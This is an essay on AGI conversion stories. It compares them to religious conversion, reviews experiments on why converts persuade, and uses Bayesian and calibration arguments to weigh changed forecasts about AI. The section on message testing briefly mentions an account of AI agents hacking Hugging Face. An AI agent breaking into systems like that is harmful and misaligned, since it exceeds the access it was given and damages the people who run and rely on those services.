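Insiders have their own vocabulary. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, is said to have led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at company meetings, according to MIT Technology Review's *Are you feeling it?* The phrase suggests that people can sense AGI, and that those who don't are missing something. Groups with special words tend to dislike outsiders' translations. When a newcomer to Nichiren Shoshu said that the movement's recruiting was just like the proselytizing of Jesus's followers, a member of several years told him that the two weren't the same at all. She said that *Shakubuku*, the movement's own word, meant an act of mercy, while proselytizing meant pressuring people.

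Snow and Machalek conclude that converts resist comparing their beliefs to anything else. Writers on AI, by contrast, readily compare it to electricity, the industrial revolution or the invention of flight, but many object when someone compares their belief to a religion. Kevin Roose objected even while conceding some similarities. Besides pride, these writers have another reason to prefer the comparison to electricity, which is that it implies AI works.

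Urgency is the most obviously religious feature of these stories. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, compares Hinton to a prophet and quotes him as saying "We're trying to wake people up", so that the public will press politicians to act. *The Immanent Frame's Digital intervention*, an essay by two scholars of religion, likens the excitement since ChatGPT to a tent revival and to the Second Great Awakening, a wave of Protestant revivals in the nineteenth-century United States. Revivalists urged haste partly because a listener might die unsaved that night, while Hinton urges it because regulation takes time, a more ordinary reason that is easier to assess.

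AI companies also have commercial reasons to convey urgency. A senior executive at one told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away. If it were further off, the executive said, the company couldn't recruit people from Jane Street, a trading firm that pays extremely well, and if it were nearly here, there would be no point in joining. A date chosen for this reason would not be evidence about the technology. Bengio and most of the programmers weren't hiring for AI companies, so they didn't have this motive.

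Writers usually end the story by addressing people who still doubt. McKinnon says that a convert who speaks to outsiders implicitly describes their present lives as the state the convert has escaped. Roose does this when he writes that he used to scoff "too". This is a friendly way to disagree, but it is slightly unfair because it treats the reader's doubt as a stage on the way to agreement, when the reader may have reasons for doubt that the writer never had.

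Religious conversion can take over a person's life. Snow and Machalek met a Nichiren Shoshu convert who said he had felt he was playing for world peace in his last two tennis tournaments. Most people in AI, like Donald Knuth, have not taken on a similar role, but a few have. Hinton has spent much of his time since 2023 warning about AI.

### Dates, membership and trying it yourself

A claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 can turn out to be wrong in 2030, but a date like this is useful only if believers accept the result. Religious predictions have also had dates. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected an apocalyptic event.

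Some believers keep their belief when events contradict it. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, began his career studying People Unlimited, a community in Arizona whose members believed they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the others decided that each person who died must have done something wrong. Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist who has covered AI for more than a decade, sees something similar in AI. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in the summer of 2025, he writes, believers moved their predictions for AGI further into the future.

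The comparison is a little unfair, because it is reasonable to move a forecast later after a disappointing model. Leaving the date alone, or saying that GPT-5 secretly was AGI, would have been much worse. Even giving the same range every year can be reasonable for a while. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving in any given year should keep saying "5 to 20 years", roughly as Hinton has. But if the chance were 20% a year, ten years would pass without AGI only about 11% of the time, so a forecaster who had waited that long should conclude that the chance was probably lower.

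Forecasts about AI are also hard to check when nobody has defined AGI. Shane Legg, who suggested the name in the 2000s and later co-founded DeepMind, told Heaven that he hadn't had an especially clear definition and hadn't felt he needed one. Dwarkesh Patel's bets, such as the one about taxes, are easier to check because they have dates, and there is no equivalent for the Last Judgment.

A second difference is that most people who change their minds about AI don't join a group. The Puritan applicant was admitted to a church and Koestler got assignments from the party, whereas Lawson got a faster way to write code. It is easier for him to be candid because he has no minister to tell him his account is wrong and no comrades to lose if he changes his mind again. This is less true of people who move into the field. When Guzey expected AGI soon, so did his friends and the people he spent time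 with at conferences, and he later took a job at a company that was trying to build it.

The third difference is that doubters can use the same tools as converts. A skeptical programmer can give Claude Code a task, whereas nobody else could hear the voice in Augustine's garden. Religious practices are open to newcomers too. People could take up chanting with Nichiren Shoshu before they understood much of its teaching, and one convert said that it had cleared her mind. Programmers who felt faster with AI were also reporting a benefit they had felt, but METR could time them, and in its first trial they were wrong about their speed. A similar trial could in principle test whether chanting clears the mind, but not whether it promotes world peace.

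A skeptic who uses an AI tool learns only whether it is useful. To judge whether AGI is near or dangerous, the skeptic has to rely on arguments and other people's testimony, as a listener in a Puritan church did.

### Does the likeness count against the belief?

Heaven (2025) makes the best-known argument from these similarities in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*. He says a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. He thinks AGI has nearly all of these. Its definition and predicted dates keep changing. Insiders talk as if they know something he doesn't, though none has ever been able to tell him what. Its promoters expect it to cure disease and end poverty. He adds that if anyone is secretly in control, it is the people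 who profit from the idea.

Heaven writes that AGI is "not exactly" a conspiracy theory, and that he doesn't mean to dismiss the "often jaw-dropping results" that believers in AGI have achieved. He wants to explain why the idea is so hard to give up. Thelot goes further, comparing warnings about AI with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world and finding the same six stages in both: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of suffering, a threat to everyone's survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot concludes from these similarities that the warnings matter less for policy and are interesting mainly for the ancient fears they reveal.

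This conclusion doesn't follow, as one of Thelot's own examples shows. In that secular story, scientists find a way to divert an asteroid just in time. If astronomers announced that a real asteroid was on its way, their warning would fit most of the six stages, including a prophecy, a threat to survival and a hope of rescue by experts. A government that ignored the warning because it sounded biblical, instead of checking the evidence for the asteroid's orbit, would be making a terrible mistake.

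Conversion stories also appear on both sides of the question. Richard Meadows describes how he stopped believing that AI would kill everyone, and his story has much the same structure as Bengio's account of moving in the opposite direction. Telling a belief as a conversion does not make it false, since people can do this with contradictory beliefs, such as that AGI is near and that it is not, and these cannot both be false.

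The resemblance could still be weak evidence against a belief if people are more likely to tell conversion stories about false beliefs than about true ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 60% of true beliefs this dramatic would attract such stories, and 80% of false ones, because false beliefs have less other support. Someone who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date should then lower it to about 43% on hearing that people tell conversion stories about it. Dismissing the idea would require a much bigger gap between the two percentages. A reader who already knows what the models can do should change their estimate even less, since that knowledge is better evidence than the style of the stories.

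A more serious version of the argument is that people have predicted the end or transformation of the world hundreds of times, and the world is still here, so the next such prediction is probably wrong too. This is a fair starting point for someone who knows nothing else, but the answer depends heavily on which predictions one counts. A physicist who warned in 1942 that a single bomb might soon destroy a city would have sounded much like a prophet. But a list of religious prophecies would have been a poor guide to whether the warning was true, because other physicists could examine the proposed mechanism. Past predictions are also a slightly biased sample, because if a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to record it.

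Heaven describes how AGI moved from the fringe to the mainstream, as belief in UFOs has partly done. Legg told him that when he and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, they got "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences. This history can't settle much either, since good and bad ideas both start with few supporters. Ben Goertzel, who put the term AGI on the cover of a book, made the opposite mistake when Heaven asked him why people were skeptical, answering that wise pundits had also said human flight would never happen. Pundits did say that, but they have also correctly predicted that many other things would never happen.

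David Krueger, an AI researcher who expects AGI in perhaps five years, called the comparison with faith "completely backwards" when Heaven put it to him, because he thinks the skeptics are the ones denying the obvious. Each side can accuse the other of this, but neither learns anything about AI by doing so. Asking what each would accept as evidence against their view is more useful. Patel had said publicly what current models lacked and could point to a change when he revised his forecast, while members of People Unlimited had nothing comparable.

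These similarities are a good reason to discount parts of the AI stories. If converts in general exaggerate how foolish they were and how suddenly they changed their minds, readers should assume that writers on AI do too, and check what they wrote at the time. But discounting a story is not a reason to believe the opposite. Someone who decides that Hinton's change of mind is not evidence should return to whatever they thought before they heard about it, which might have been that AGI was near.

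A person can also believe AI is dangerous without accepting the religious ideas about it. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organize the 2023 letter asking for a pause in training powerful AI, told Fauria that the scientific case for people merging with machines was no stronger than the case for an afterlife. He called the race to build superhuman AI a "pseudoreligious pursuit". He thinks some of the people building AI are behaving like a cult, but that what they are building may still be dangerous.

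Heaven's strongest objections don't depend on the comparison with conspiracy theories. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a company can increase by adding data and computing power, since brilliant people are often bad at ordinary things. He also quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who said there was no real evidence that AGI was coming. The first objection works well against anyone who infers from AI's success in mathematics that it will soon be good at everything, but AGI needs only enough separate abilities. Vallor's statement looked stronger in October 2025, when GPT-5 had just disappointed people, than it did a year later, after OpenAI's AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem that Patel cites. That result is evidence that AGI is near, though not proof, and comparisons with the Book of Revelation don't weaken it.

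## Why the form persuades, and what a reader should infer from it

Churches and political campaigns have long put converts in front of audiences, assuming they are persuasive. In "Confessions of a Republican", a 1964 television advertisement for President Lyndon Johnson, an actor explained why he was deserting his party. Yet Lyons and colleagues found surprisingly few experiments on such messages, and ran their own to compare two explanations of why converts might persuade people.

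One explanation is that admitting a mistake hurts the convert. Former allies may cut the convert off from money or contacts, and most people hate saying they were wrong. A *costly signal* is a statement that people believe partly because making it harms the speaker. Politicians who criticize their own party gain credibility this way, often even with voters on the other side. If this explanation is right, audiences should trust a convert more than a lifelong supporter who gives the same arguments.

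The other explanation is that a convert's case seems better argued. A *two-sided message* states the opposing view and then answers it, and earlier research found such messages more persuasive than one-sided ones. Converts produce them almost automatically, because they have to say what they used to believe and why they stopped. If this explanation is right, audiences should rate a convert's arguments more highly, whether or not they trust the speaker more.

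Writers on AI vary a lot in how much they risk by telling a conversion story. The security specialist who used Claude Code and hated it expected readers to call him a hypocrite. Matt Shumer had little to lose, since he sells AI software and had never been a skeptic. The risk has probably also fallen as such stories have become common.

### The Lynas experiment

Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist, helped lead the movement against genetically modified crops. In 2013 he told a farming conference in Oxford that he had been wrong. In the spring of 2017, Lyons and colleagues showed each of 727 American adults one of three clips from his talk.

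In the first clip, which lasts 90 seconds, Lynas only argues for GM crops. He says they need less insecticide, farmers in developing countries have gained billions of dollars from them, farmers in India and Brazil wanted them enough to use pirated seed, and the technology is safer and more precise than conventional breeding. In the second clip, which is about as long, he says he used to believe the opposite of each claim and now considers those beliefs myths. In the third clip, which lasts more than three minutes, he also explains what changed his mind. He realized that he relied on science when he campaigned about climate change but rejected it when he campaigned against GM crops, so he read the research.

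Both conversion clips raised viewers' ratings of the arguments by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale. Neither clearly changed how credible viewers found Lynas. The estimated gains were 0.02 points for the shorter clip and 0.13 for the longer one, well within the margin of error.

The researchers measured attitudes to GM food by combining five answers, such as whether people would be comfortable eating it, into one standardized scale. Each extra point of perceived argument strength was associated with a 0.53 higher score on this scale. The conversion clips raised perceived argument strength by 0.28 points, and this increase improved attitudes by about 0.15 (0.28 × 0.53), or a fifth of the standard deviation among viewers.

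Lyons and colleagues concluded that converts persuade through strong arguments rather than costly signals. They found no difference between the two conversion clips, and so detected no added effect from Lynas's account of what changed his mind. Most writers on AI spend much of their essay on that part of the story.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Once the researchers accounted for argument strength and credibility, the conversion clips had a small effect in the opposite direction (−0.06 for the shorter clip and −0.02 for the longer one). Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, but including them leaves a total benefit of only about 0.08 for the shorter clip and 0.13 for the longer one.

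The test of credibility was also less sensitive than it looks. Of those who saw the plain argument, 54% said Lynas had changed his mind, compared with just over 90% of those who saw a conversion clip. This overlap would hide part of any extra trust that converts receive. For the longer clip, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on credibility runs from about −0.09 to 0.35, so a gain in trust as large as the gain in argument strength is still possible.

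The measure of argument strength also overlaps with the attitude it is supposed to explain. After answering the questions about their attitudes, viewers rated each argument partly by how much they agreed with it and whether it made them feel confident about GM crops. Someone who had warmed to GM food for any reason, including trust in Lynas, would probably have rated the arguments more highly.

The most useful comparison to add would be a lifelong supporter of GM crops who states the same four myths and answers them. Without it, the experiment can't show whether having once believed the myths makes a speaker more persuasive. If it doesn't, writers on AI could persuade readers just as well by answering the best objections, without saying they once held them.

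The experiment also tested only one speaker on one topic, and only 8% of viewers said they knew a lot about GM food. Lyons told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the result made him more hopeful about issues that "haven't been totally polluted by ideology". AI was probably one of those issues for most people when ChatGPT came out, but it is less so now that American politicians campaign on it.

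### Experiments in which trust did matter

Two older studies support the idea that people trust converts more. Lyons and colleagues describe a 1973 experiment by Dutton, in which speakers who had abandoned a comfortable position seemed more trustworthy, and changed more opinions, than speakers who repeated their organization's official line. Levine and Valle (1975), in *The convert as a credible communicator*, attributed a message against alcohol to either a former alcoholic or a lifelong teetotaller. When the message was worded impersonally, people rated the former alcoholic and his message more favourably. The text was identical for both speakers, so the two-sided explanation can't account for the difference.

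However, a former alcoholic, like an ex-communist, knows his subject firsthand, so people may have been impressed by his experience rather than by what he stood to lose by confessing.

Levine and Valle also found that people preferred the former alcoholic when he had once drunk far more than they did, and when he told the story in the first person. If the same is true of former beliefs, writers have a reason to exaggerate how skeptical they were.

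Reich and Tormala (2013), in *When contradictions foster persuasion*, found that people who hear someone contradict an earlier opinion try to work out why. If the arguments are strong, listeners assume the speaker has thought harder or learned something new, and they find the speaker more persuasive than if the opinion had never changed. If the arguments are weak, listeners infer less flattering reasons for the change, and it can make the speaker less persuasive. The advantage also appeared only when listeners already trusted the speaker a great deal. This would help explain why Kevin Roose's column could impress his regular readers and infuriate the writer at Defector.

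Lyons and colleagues also looked for this effect and didn't find it. Viewers who saw the conversion clips were no more likely to think Lynas was thoughtful and well informed. GMWatch, a website that campaigns against GM crops, suggested that Lynas's conversion story might be part of a carefully crafted public relations effort.

### Tests on people who share the old belief

Researchers testing conversion stories about COVID-19 vaccines could study people who still held the convert's old belief. In late 2020 and early 2021, Conlin, Baker, Zhang and colleagues compared three conversion messages with three that simply recommended vaccination (*Facing the Strain*, 2022). In the conversion messages, Jamie has doubts about the vaccine until a brother-in-law who is a doctor says it is safe and effective (University of Kansas, *Study finds conversion messages effective in reaching vaccine-hesitant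 populations*, 2022).

Among people who were very hesitant about vaccines, Jamie's story worked better than plain advocacy by making the source seem more credible, the opposite of what Lyons and colleagues had found. Among less hesitant people, the story affected them by changing how much they mentally argued with it. The simplest way to reconcile the two experiments is that people trust a convert who used to share their current view. Few of the Americans who watched Lynas had strong views about GM crops, so few would have seen themselves in him.

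Conlin's next experiment, which used only unvaccinated adults, fits this. It compared stories from people who had changed their minds after catching COVID-19 with stories from people who said they had always intended to get the vaccine after an infection. The University of Kansas' *Study shows narrative conversion messages boost attitudes about COVID vaccinations* describes a chain of effects in which readers saw the convert as similar to themselves, then found the argument more convincing, then thought better of the vaccine. The conversion stories improved attitudes directly, but reduced resistance to vaccination only through this chain.

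If this also holds for AI, Nolan Lawson should be most persuasive to programmers who still consider language models toys, and Yoshua Bengio to researchers who think the danger is decades away. For readers who have no particular view, a plain argument might be as persuasive as a conversion story.

*Reducing COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy among African Americans* (Huang and Green, 2022) is also a good test of whether a story is needed at all. Huang and Green randomly assigned 394 unvaccinated African Americans to five groups. One group read about a doctor who overcame doubts about the vaccine, another read about a doctor who had supported it from the start, and a third read plain facts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The fourth group wrote down arguments that might persuade themselves. The fifth, a comparison group, read an article of similar length about artificial intelligence.

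Participants then said how likely they were to get the vaccine, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What participants read or did | Intention to get the vaccine |
|---|---|
| Plain facts from the CDC | 4.63 |
| The doctor who changed her mind | 4.17 |
| The doctor who was always in favour | 3.53 |
| The article about artificial intelligence | 3.34 |
| Wrote their own arguments | 3.18 |

A conversion story may be the most persuasive kind of story and still persuade no better than a good list of facts. In Huang and Green's study, the convert clearly did better than the doctor who had never doubted. Readers thought she was more like them and felt less pressure from her to decide one way or the other. But the plain facts did at least as well as her story on intentions, and better on beliefs about the vaccine, although people spent about 75 seconds less reading them. Huang and Green hadn't expected the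 facts to do so well.

### When a change of mind looks like hypocrisy

Other researchers have found that people think less of leaders who change their minds. *Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes 15 studies by the psychologist Tamar Kreps and her colleagues, with nearly 6,000 participants. In one, a member of Congress took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage, for either moral or practical reasons, and later reversed it. Participants saw members who had given moral reasons as more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support after the reversal, even when they agreed with the new position. The effect was modest and largely depended on the first position having been a moral one.

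Most former doubters about AI had made a prediction, not a moral commitment, so they should face little criticism for changing their minds. A writer who had called any use of AI wrong would face more. This may be one reason why *I used AI. It worked. I hated it* makes clear that its author's moral objections haven't changed.

Certainty seems to matter as well as morality. *The Surprising Role of … Surprise … in Hypocrisy* (Kellogg Insight, 2023) describes experiments by Jacob Teeny and colleagues in which people read about a man who served vanilla ice cream at a party after strongly advocating chocolate. They thought him more hypocritical than a man who had preferred chocolate only mildly. Teeny attributes this to surprise, because a reversal surprises people more when the person had sounded more certain. Douglas Hofstadter had hedged his forecast about conscious machines, so he was fairly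 well protected from seeming hypocritical.

An account of the turning event may mainly protect the writer's reputation, even if, as in the Lynas experiment, it doesn't make the argument more persuasive. In another of Teeny's experiments, a man who opposed the death penalty voted for it. People judged him less harshly if they knew that he had accidentally attended an event where speakers defended it. Kreps's team found that participants saw a leader as more courageous if the change of mind followed a transformative experience, such as spending time with a prisoner on death row, though they still saw the leader as hypocritical.

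The philosopher Kyle Fritz objects that the hypocrisy studies leave out much of what people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. In *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership* (2023), he argues that leaders could supply those details themselves. An essay of several thousand words has room for details that a two-sentence vignette leaves out, so the studies are probably a better guide to how people react to a headline about a convert than to the convert's own essay.

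### Tests of messages about AI

No published experiment seems to have tested conversion stories about AI, for example by randomly assigning readers to either a former skeptic's case for AGI or the same case from someone who always believed it. A few studies of other messages about AI are similar enough to be useful.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard on the argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who gave the talk, has argued this for years, so he wasn't a convert. But the event was two-sided, because Greg Kestin spent about 35 minutes putting questions and counterarguments to him. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. There was no comparison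 group, and the speaker was one of the two researchers, but the result fits the idea that answering objections persuades people, especially newcomers. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the 10 who called themselves experts did.

*AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) provides some evidence against relying on statements that go against the speaker's own interest. Engagious, a message-testing firm, first told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. A company head who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interest, but only liberals found the message fairly convincing. In the next round, the firm replaced the three men with a simple account of how AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and the new message was much more persuasive.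 Other changes the firm made between rounds may have helped. Still, many people may suspect that warnings from company heads are really advertising.

Stories seem to work better than statistics. In an experiment led by Tabi Ward and reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people read about harms such as deepfakes or dangerous chatbots. All the versions made people more concerned, but those about one named or identifiable victim did so more than those with statistics, because people found them more vivid. Conversion stories also feature one identifiable person, though usually an amazed programmer rather than a victim.

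A conversion story's power to persuade depends on its subject as well as its form. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while those about extinction did worst in every demographic group. A convert who fears for programmers' jobs may therefore mobilize more people than one who fears for humanity, even if both tell their stories equally well.

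### What one conversion is worth

None of these experiments measures whether people *should* believe a convert. The clip people watched didn't affect how safe GM crops were. A reader can work out how strong a conversion story is as evidence by using Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a probability.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, or odds of 1:4. Then a well-known doubter announces a change of mind. The reader should multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such an announcement if AGI is near divided by its probability if AGI isn't near. If the announcement is twice as likely when AGI is near, the odds become 2:4 and the probability rises to 33%.

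The ratio of two is invented, and the right figure depends on the story. A programmer who reports that an agent fixed a difficult bug would probably have written almost the same post if AGI were 40 years away, so the ratio for that post is barely above one. The ratio should be higher for a story from a researcher who said in advance what would change their mind and then saw it happen.

Bayes' rule also shows how much more persuasive a confession should be when making it harms the writer. Suppose that if AGI is far off, half of all conversion stories come from honest people and half from people with something to sell. If AGI is near, honest conversions are three times as common, but the sellers tell their stories just as often. Conversion stories are then twice as common overall when AGI is near, so reading one should raise a reader's probability that it is near from 20% to 33%. If confessing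 did enough harm to deter all the sellers, the stories would be three times as common when AGI is near, and the probability would rise to 43%. The harm can't add more than that in this example, because removing dishonest stories doesn't make the honest ones correct.

### What ten conversions are worth

Suppose the reader comes across ten such stories. If each is independent evidence with a ratio of two, the combined ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The odds go from 1:4 to 256:1, and the reader should be 99.6% sure that AGI is near.

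This is badly wrong if all ten writers are reacting to the same event. Suppose a remarkable new model is twice as likely to appear if AGI is near, and that once it appears, all ten writers will convert whether AGI is near or not. The reader learns from the first story that the model has appeared, and learns nothing more from the other nine, because those writers would have converted either way. The probability therefore stays at 33%, where it was after one story. A reader who had already used the model and accounted for it in the original 20% should stay at 20%.

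| How the ten stories are related | Combined ratio | Chance that AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| Each is independent evidence | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| All react to one event and add nothing else | 2 | 33% |
| All react to one event, and each adds a little (a ratio of 1.1) | 5.2 | 56% |
| All react to an event the reader has already counted | 1 | 20% |

Most real cases fall between complete independence and complete overlap. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio reacted to the same few models, many programmers to the same November releases, and Roose and Ezra Klein partly to the same sources. David Brooks changed his mind because Hofstadter had. If every story since 2022 was prompted by one of four developments, from ChatGPT to the mathematical results of 2026, and each development has a ratio of two, the reader ends up at 80%. Even given these made-up ratios, that is probably too high, because the four developments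 aren't independent. Better coding agents were much less surprising once GPT-4 existed.

The stories can still add information beyond the events that prompted them, as Bengio's did when he recognized what GPT-4 meant for his own papers. Ten programmers who each try an agent on their own code have run ten partly separate tests of whether it works. Even if the same release prompted all ten, their stories are close to independent evidence that AI is useful, unless they all misjudge their own speed in the same way.

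### The people who don't write

Readers hear mostly from people who changed their minds, because those who kept their views have little to announce. The Harvard survey shows how misleading this can be. After the talk, 29 of the 89 people raised their estimate of the risk, 6 lowered it, and 54 left it unchanged. If everyone who changed their estimate had written an essay about it and nobody else had, 83% of the essays would have been by people who had become more worried, although only about a third of the audience had.

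The audience was also unusual before anyone spoke. Its median estimate of the risk was around 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey. Kestin and Soares note that the wording differed slightly and that AI had improved in between, but also that people chose to attend. People who read or write essays about AGI also choose to do so.

Selection can make a conversion story almost worthless as evidence, even if conversions are more common when AGI is near. Suppose 1,000 doubters have blogs, and 4% of them will convert within two years if AGI is near and 2% if it isn't. That gives about 40 essays in one case and 20 in the other, and someone who reads five of them can't tell which case they are in. The two-to-one ratio applies to a doubter chosen in advance, but the reader has seen only those who converted.

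A reader can get around this by listing doubters today, looking them up in a year, and counting everyone on the list. Say it has ten names, and each person has a 40% chance of converting if AGI is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. A year later, two of them have published conversion essays. Someone who saw only those essays would double the odds twice, raising their estimate that AGI is near from 20% to 50%. But each of the eight who didn't convert multiplies the odds by three quarters (60% divided by 80%). If we treat all ten as independent for simplicity, the combined ratio is 0.4, and the reader should lower the estimate from 20% to 9%.

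## Whether the form invites overcorrection

*Overcorrection* means moving further toward a new belief than the evidence supports, often in reaction to having been wrong. Conversion stories seem likely to encourage it, because the form needs two opposing beliefs. Raising an estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years from 20% to 35% is a real update, but it makes a much weaker story than going from 5% to 95%. A reader who lists ten doubters and checks on them a year later will learn how many converted, but not whether the converts overcorrected.

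A big change in belief can also be exactly right, so readers need some idea of how far a calibrated person's beliefs should move. Probability theory partly answers that question.

### Why nobody should expect to convert

Suppose a doubter gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. A company will release a new model next year, and the doubter thinks it has an even chance of being impressive. If it is, the doubter expects to say 30%. The doubter must then expect to say 10% if it isn't, because today's estimate has to equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each one is:

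0.20 = (0.5 × 0.30) + (0.5 × 0.10)

A calibrated person can't expect future evidence to raise their estimate on average, because they would already have raised it. Suppose a doubter says 20% today, and would say 30% after seeing a good model but stay at 20% after seeing a bad one. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the doubter should say 25% today.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to AI in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, an essay from May 2023. He points out that people can often predict the direction of their next update. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in a newspaper, will almost certainly end up at 100%. But a 99% chance of rising by one point is balanced by a 1% chance of falling by 99 points, so the expected change is zero.

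Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI when they tried GPT-4. This made sense for people whom GPT-4 surprised, but many had expected AI to keep improving. He illustrates their mistake with GPT-6, which didn't exist yet. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if they saw such a model, and at 10% if GPT-6 turned out to be feeble. Their estimate today should be 42%. But GPT-6 is far away and hard to imagine, so they guess that they would put the chance at only 20% after seeing a scary-smart model, which makes their overall estimate 18%. When GPT-6 arrives and is as smart as they expected, their estimate jumps to 50%.

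That jump would make a good conversion story, with GPT-6 as the turning point. But GPT-6 did roughly what this person had predicted, and most of the error was in the original 18%. A sharp conversion may therefore correct an earlier failure to update.

Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In a report on AI risk, he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if he ever faced such machines, he would put the danger at only about 8%. He soon realized he would be far more frightened than that, so 5% was too low. He recommends that people who expect to be alarmed later be more alarmed now.

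The advice works only for people who trust their later judgment. Someone with a fear of flying knows they will expect a crash once on the plane, but this is no reason to expect one today. The Reflection Principle is a philosophical rule for deferring to one's future self, and *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2007) amends it for cases in which the future self has lost information. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self, who will have seen more, but a person who expects to spend next year in San Francisco among friends excited about AI might reasonably trust theirs less.

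Some people should also expect to grow more worried before they grow less worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are drifting down a river and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of killing you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign halfway down will tell you so. You will probably find no sign, and your estimate of the risk will then rise to 10%. Someone who expects AGI but thinks it will probably be safe is in a similar position as AGI approaches. But the missing sign only justifies moving from 8% to 10%. Anyone who moves from 8% to 50% must have learned something else or been wrong before.

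### Two tests of a changed mind

A calibrated person can make large conversions only so often. If such a person gives each of 900 unrelated claims a 10% chance of being true, about 90 of them are true. If more than 100 of the claims later reached 90%, more than 90 of those would have to be true, which is more than there are. So at most 100 of the 900, or 1 in 9, can ever reach 90%. Carlsmith gives the general rule that the chance of your probability growing by a factor of *x* is never more than 1 in *x*.

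If Yoshua Bengio's published ranges meant 5% and then 95%, a calibrated person would make a shift that large at most one time in 19. A calibrated person could make an update like Dwarkesh Patel's, which was much smaller, at most about half the time.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides another test for beliefs that go back and forth. It measures *movement* as the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability, and *uncertainty* as p(1 − p), which is zero when someone is sure and highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 50%. It proves that a calibrated person's movement will on average equal the fall in their uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should also be getting surer of the answer.

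Two coin tosses show how this works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, and the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, which happens half the time, the chance drops to zero and the movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, and the movement is 0.0625 + 0.25, or 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

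A writer's probability of AGI by some date might go from 10% to 70%, back to 30%, and then up to 90%. The movement is 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.36, or 0.88. The uncertainty is 0.09 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen. The writer is now as sure that AGI will arrive by that date as they once were that it wouldn't.

A single jump from 10% to 90% also doesn't reduce uncertainty, and its movement is 0.64. But a calibrated doubter with a 1 in 9 chance of making that jump has an 8 in 9 chance of dropping to 0% instead. Averaged over both outcomes, the movement and the reduction in uncertainty are each 0.08. Doubters who drop to 0% only become more confident in their doubt, and probably don't write essays about it.

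A single person's path of forecasts proves little about whether they updated badly. If a calibrated person starts at 10%, their total movement averages no more than 0.09, so a movement of 0.88 could still happen about one time in ten. The movement would have to exceed 1.8 for us to conclude at the usual 95% level that one person was updating badly. In a 2019 draft of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin add that a single path with very little movement can never fail the test. Someone who has said 10% for 15 years may be stubborn or may be right, and we can't tell which from the forecasts alone.

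Counting many people doesn't solve the problem if they are all reacting to the same events. The limit of 1 in 9 applies across many unrelated questions, and "Is AGI near?" is only one question. If a thousand doubters all went from 10% to 90% in the same year, they might all be overreacting, or this might be the one case in nine where the evidence did arrive.

Augenblick and Rabin could test people properly because they had forecasts from more than 3,000 people about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, forecasters shifted their forecasts about 20% more than they should have. Those who shifted a lot on one event tended to do so on others, which suggests that Alexey Guzey's repeated reversals may partly reflect a lasting trait.

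Augenblick and Rabin also distinguish two reasons people's beliefs move too much. Some people overreact to new evidence and end up too sure. Others give too little weight to what they knew before and end up less sure than they should be. A conversion story could encourage either mistake, because it gives most of its space to one turning event and may dismiss the writer's earlier reasons as naive, although some may still be good.

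### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Few have published as many dated changes of mind about AI as the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The table shows the median forecasts of two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland (the dates by which each thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving). Their definition of AGI is stricter than most because it requires an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

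| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range for all the authors) | Same range |

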